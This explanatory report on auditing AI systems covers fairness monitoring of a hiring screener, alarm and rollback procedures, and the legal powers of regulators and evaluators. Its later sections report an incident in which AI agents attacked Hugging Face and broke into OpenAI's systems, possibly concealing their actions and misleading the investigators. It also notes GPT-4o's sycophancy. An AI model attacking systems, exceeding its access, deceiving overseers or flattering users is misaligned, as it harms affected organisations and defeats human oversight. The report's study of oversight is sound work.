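Baumeister and colleagues also replayed the COMPAS data in date order. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so the monitor could not confirm a false positive until two years after the first screening. It then detected unfairness in less than a month. They consider the two-year wait minor for a tool that stays in use for a long time. But the data covers screenings in 2013 and 2014, so every defendant in it would have been screened before the alarm.

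#### Similar people, different decisions

Gupta and colleagues built Clemont, a monitor that compares each new decision with all earlier ones and flags similar inputs with different outputs. For the screener, it could show a recruiter two nearly identical résumés with scores of 0.45 and 0.70. The auditor has to define "similar" and "different", and should compare scores instead of decisions, because any threshold will separate some people who are almost alike.

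A monitor that measures gaps between groups can keep a few totals and discard the individual decisions, but Clemont has to store every decision. The version that used the least memory needed about 220 to 250 megabytes on three datasets about people, the largest with 48,800 records. For large photographs, with about 150,000 values each, one version needed 75 gigabytes. In most tests, checking a decision took anywhere from about a millisecond or less to several seconds, but some searches through large photographs took longer.

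Comparing the new case with every old one was the fastest method on all these benchmarks. More elaborate indexes help mainly when the history is very long, and Gupta and colleagues tested them on up to 10.5 million records. The retail chain receives about 12,000 applications a year, so the simple method would be enough.

### From an alarm to a decision

An alarm is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on it. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that it is often unclear what to do when a monitor detects an anomaly, who should fix it and what should trigger a new evaluation. The vendor and the chain could settle these questions in their contract.

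| Event | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| A betting score for the 10-point limit reaches 10 | The auditor checks the logs for faults, such as missing group labels |
| The score reaches 40 | The chain stops automatic rejections and the auditor investigates |
| The chain wants a new threshold | The auditor recalculates the gap from stored scores first |
| The vendor adds an input or changes what the model predicts | A new audit before release |
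| Several applicants report the same fault | A named person reads the cases within a week |

The first alarm level is deliberately sensitive. A screener within the limit could have up to a 20% chance of reaching it, which is acceptable if the response is to check a file but too high for shutting down the system.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version, so the vendor must keep that version in working order, along with its prompt, parser and settings. Rollback suits a fault that an update introduced, as with GPT-4o. It may not close a gap that grew because different people began to apply, since the earlier version would treat them the same way as the current one. It also does not help applicants the faulty version has already rejected, so the chain should use its logs to find them and review their applications.

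#### Agreeing changes in advance

If every update needed a new audit, the vendor might delay useful fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one.

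A 2024 FDA draft guidance for all medical devices calls for strict predetermined change control plans. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), the manufacturer should give a reason for each change and set the criteria for testing it beforehand. Another law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, adds that a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

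The screener's plan could let the vendor retrain the model every three months on new applications. Each new version would have to keep the selection gap within 10 points and lose no more than one point of accuracy on test résumés that the auditor holds. The plan would not cover new inputs or a new prediction target.

Such a plan can only catch faults that its criteria cover. The April update to GPT-4o would probably have passed a plan based on OpenAI's existing automated tests and user trials, because none of them measured sycophancy. The plan should also let experienced testers delay a release when something seems wrong, even if the release meets every criterion.

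### Privacy and slow outcomes

Monitoring requires a company to keep records it might otherwise delete. Résumés reveal a lot about people, and conversations with a chatbot can reveal more. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and activity details could identify people even in a log without names.

The auditor can reduce this privacy risk by using only the records needed to check each claim. To monitor selection rates, the chain could add each decision to its group's total and delete the link to the applicant soon afterwards. Finding similar applicants who got different decisions requires individual records, so the chain could limit that search to one month a year and remove names and addresses from the résumés. Both methods have drawbacks. For example, if the chain deletes the links too early, it can't identify the people harmed by a fault discovered later.

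Continuous monitoring is also a poor way to measure accuracy when outcomes take a long time to appear. If the chain judges its staff after a year in the job, a monitor that starts in January has no outcomes until the following January, and the vendor may have replaced the model several times by then. A periodic audit can estimate accuracy sooner by asking a panel to assess a sample of current applicants, including those the screener rejected. The panel's judgement is only a substitute for job performance, but it allows the audit to test the version in use.

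The chain could therefore convene a panel once or twice a year but monitor selection rates, versions, overrides and complaints continuously, since that information is available immediately. A yearly audit alone could easily have missed the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in less than a week.

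## Legal powers to obtain access and enforce findings

The screener's auditor has worked under contracts that the vendor and the retail chain could have refused to sign. Some laws let a regulator or researcher demand evidence without the company's consent, while others only require the company to publish information or hire an auditor.

| Law | Who gets access | To what | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
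| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National regulators | Documents and datasets, sometimes source code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, then the model | The same |
| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission, national regulators, auditors and vetted researchers | Data and systems of the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
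| California's AB 2013 | The public | A summary of training data | None in the law itself |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The public | A summary of a bias audit | $1,500 per violation, with each day of use counted separately |
| California's SB 53 | The public and the state | Safety frameworks and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and the state | Safety frameworks and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

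### The EU AI Act

#### High-risk systems

The AI Act classifies tools that filter job applications as high-risk. A vendor that sells one in the European Union must write technical documentation covering the data, the design choices and the tests, and keep it for ten years. Vendors and employers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

National market surveillance authorities, the regulators who check products on sale, can demand full access to this documentation and to the training, validation and test data. They can get the source code only if they give reasons, and only if they both need it to judge whether the system complies and have been unable to settle the question with tests based on the data and documents.

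The Act mentions access to the trained model and its parameters only in its rules for notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some products before sale. These bodies too must exhaust other reasonable means before they get that access. But vendors of hiring tools certify their own products, so no notified body would examine the screener.

This order suits disputes about labels or the prediction target, which documents and data can often settle. It works poorly for claims about adversaries, because the strongest tests of those claims require the model's weights from the start.

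Public bodies that enforce equality law can also request the documentation and, if it isn't enough, ask the regulator to organise a test of the system. A rejected applicant can complain to the regulator and ask the employer to explain the screener's role in the decision. The Act gives no right of access to an auditor hired by the retail chain.

The vendor must also monitor the system throughout its life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory selection gap might qualify.

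None of this applies to the screener yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A screener already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

#### General-purpose models

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as the language model that summarises résumés. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules in steps.

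1. It requests documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk on the scale of the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. For the evaluation, it can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
4. It can then require the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

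The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access as well as for breaking the underlying rules. Developers rarely face consequences for refusing a private auditor.

### Disclosure of training data

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template includes a list of the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets used to train generative AI, including their sources, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

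A newspaper that finds its domain on such a list learns more than it could from most membership inference tests. But the list doesn't identify individual articles, and neither rule lets the newspaper inspect the data to check the list. The rules also don't cover the screener's 20,000 past applications, because the scoring model is neither generative nor general-purpose.

### The Digital Services Act

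The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right of access that the AI Act doesn't. This right applies to online platforms and search engines, including LinkedIn, that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Each of these companies must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and in the previous 12 months the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommended measures or justify refusing them.

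Researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data. They have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include discrimination. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. A researcher could therefore try to obtain data on whether LinkedIn shows men and women the same jobs, but couldn't use this law to get data from the retail chain.

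The Commission has enforced part of these rules, fining X €120 million in December 2025 for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers and employment agencies since July 2023. An employer can't use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

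The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The law does not cover age or disability. If a category makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor can leave out its impact ratio but must still report the number of applicants and their selection or scoring rate. The summary also gives the source of the data and the number of people whose category is unknown. The city's guidance rules out estimating sex or race from proxies.

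The data should come from real use of the tool. Test data is allowed if there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, but the summary must explain how the auditor obtained the test data. An employer can rely on an audit of several employers' pooled records if that employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a low impact ratio at one of them. In the earlier month of applications, the retail chain passed 300 of 600 men and 140 of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose another employer passed 300 of 600 men and 220 of 400 women. Together, the two employers passed 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.90, and both could publish that figure.

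#### What the law leaves out

The law doesn't specify what auditors may see and gives them no right to the model, the code or even the decisions. It makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the evidence. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

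The audit law also sets no pass mark, so the retail chain could publish its ratio of 0.70, change nothing, and comply in full. The published figure could help an applicant sue under discrimination law, which gives an employer with a bad result a reason to decide that the audit law doesn't apply to it.

The city's definition of a hiring tool makes that decision easier. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The screener counts because it rejects people automatically. The screener might not count if recruiters read every application and treated its score as one factor among several.

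#### What compliance looked like

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the remaining employers may have broken the law, while others may have used no such tool or decided that theirs was exempt. The investigators could not tell which, and neither could an applicant.

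The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline were not routed to the department correctly.

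An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500 in penalties, based on $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364. But a department that waits for complaints will seldom collect that much, because applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them.

### Rules for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe how they use outside evaluators. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law gives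 an outside auditor a right to examine a model.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. New York City's experience suggests one pitfall is that a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if the auditor can't get the evidence.

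#### "Appropriate" access in the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define in practical terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al.) proposes three levels of access, each including the ones before it, and matches them to standards named in the code.

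| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's full reasoning | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, performance of safeguards | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks words | How the company ran its own tests | State of the art |
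| AL3 | Activations, gradients, training with a custom objective | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports | More innovative |

AL1 might suit a minor update, and AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the results. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels, which is the code's norm for most evaluations, and longer at AL3. In practice, evaluators have often had less time. For example, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

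Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they could judge current practice only from public information. Tying "appropriate" to best practice also lets companies set the standard through their own practices. If every developer offers only query access, that becomes best practice, even though the paper expects AL1 evaluations to find only obvious vulnerabilities.

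Unlike access levels, the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues measure how much deception an audit could rule out. An evaluator with AL3 access still provides only limited assurance if they have to take the company's word that the model they examined is the one in use. The paper recommends the first assurance level, which it calls the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. A law that required "an independent audit" without specifying both an access level and an assurance level would leave the auditor and the company to negotiate them.

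### An inquiry on the company's terms

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the negotiated terms of the outside inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three researchers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

- *Time.* OpenAI first planned two days. It invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data, which brought the total to six.
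- *Questions.* The seven agreed questions covered matters such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned repairs were out of scope.
- *Data.* OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts at first, and on the third visit added an overlapping set of 1,196. The researchers estimate that the data covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on their main message board.
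- *Staff.* The researchers spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
- *Money.* They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.
- *Publication.* Besides its right to make redactions, OpenAI limited word-for-word extracts of the models' reasoning to 30. The private report had more than 100.

Without the extra visits after the planned two days, the report would have had to rely on the first set of transcripts. Those came from a search for signs of intrusion, so they could have left out agents that used the message board but did not attack.

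The transcripts were so long that the researchers used AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. An inquiry with more time could have used human readers or another developer's model to check more of that work.

The inquiry was not designed to establish why the models behaved as they did. To find out why, METR says investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, someone would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed.

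It isn't clear that the Commission could compel this. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing of a model before it goes on the market.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, replied within days with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

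OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. One of them, the non-profit research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| What the letter asks for | What Transluce gets for six weeks |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff |
| The access of a highly privileged employee | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts |
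| Redactions only to protect listed interests, through a time-limited process | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information |
| Public release of findings and evidence | No published results about internal-only models |
| Unfiltered contact with the board | The full report goes to a board safety committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The most serious limit is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so under these terms an assessor who had discovered its behaviour beforehand could have told the board committee but not the public.

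The other three assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will analyse them during training. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluation with such deep access to a closed model. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

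Critics say in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another term, which bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

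OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The first point is only partly right, because the AI Evaluator Forum already had a general standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, and had set out conditions for embedding in its letter two months earlier.

#### How independent the evaluators are

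In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members are independent at all. He points to shared board members, staff who used to work for AI companies, and funding from charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) adds that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators.

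Shared funders and former jobs don't show that any particular finding is wrong. The concern about future access is stronger because METR provides direct evidence for it. METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that worries about discouraging future inquiries affected how it drafted and redacted the Hugging Face report. It deserves credit for disclosing this, and it stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell what a researcher without that worry would have written.

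Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, since access is valuable too. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would help more. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a proposal for pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In OpenAI's pilot, by contrast, the company picked the assessors and can decline to renew the arrangement.

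### From a finding to a consequence

If an EU regulator finds in 2028 that a newly sold screener discriminates against women, it can order the vendor to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the vendor doesn't act, the regulator can ban or restrict the system in its country and tell the other member states. It can also impose a fine. The AI Act doesn't compensate the women the screener rejected, so they would have to sue under equality law.

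In the United States, a lawsuit can also provide access. During discovery, the stage when each side has to hand over relevant evidence, a court can order a company to produce data, test results and emails that it would not give an auditor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that the software company's screening tools discriminate. In May 2025 a federal court let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. But claimants have to persuade a judge that their case is plausible before they see most of the evidence. They also now get less help from the government, because an executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects.

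A settlement can require a company to act on a finding and have the results checked. In 2022 the US Justice Department settled a case against Meta over which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. The penalty was only $115,054, the legal maximum. But Meta also agreed to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. By the end of 2023, the difference by sex had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and an outside reviewer checked the results.

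Most findings don't get this far. The chain from evidence to consequence can break in several places.

- *No audit takes place.* A New York employer can decide that its tool is exempt, and few people are in a position to object.
- *The auditor can't see the cause.* Local Law 144 produces a ratio, but no right to the labels or design records that would explain it.
- *The auditor can't publish.* Findings about an internal-only model may stop at a board committee that has no duty to act on them.
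- *A bad result has no legal effect.* No rule turns an impact ratio of 0.70 into an order to fix the screener.
- *The regulator doesn't look.* The city department found one problem where the comptroller's auditors found 17.
- *The penalty is too small.* For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the $1 million maximum under SB 53 is 0.2% of a year's income, which may be less than it would earn by releasing a model a week earlier.

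A contract can solve some of these problems for one system. The retail chain could use it to protect the auditor's right to publish the selection gap and to make payments to the vendor depend on the gap staying within 10 points. It would need to write those terms before the audit, while neither company knows the result.
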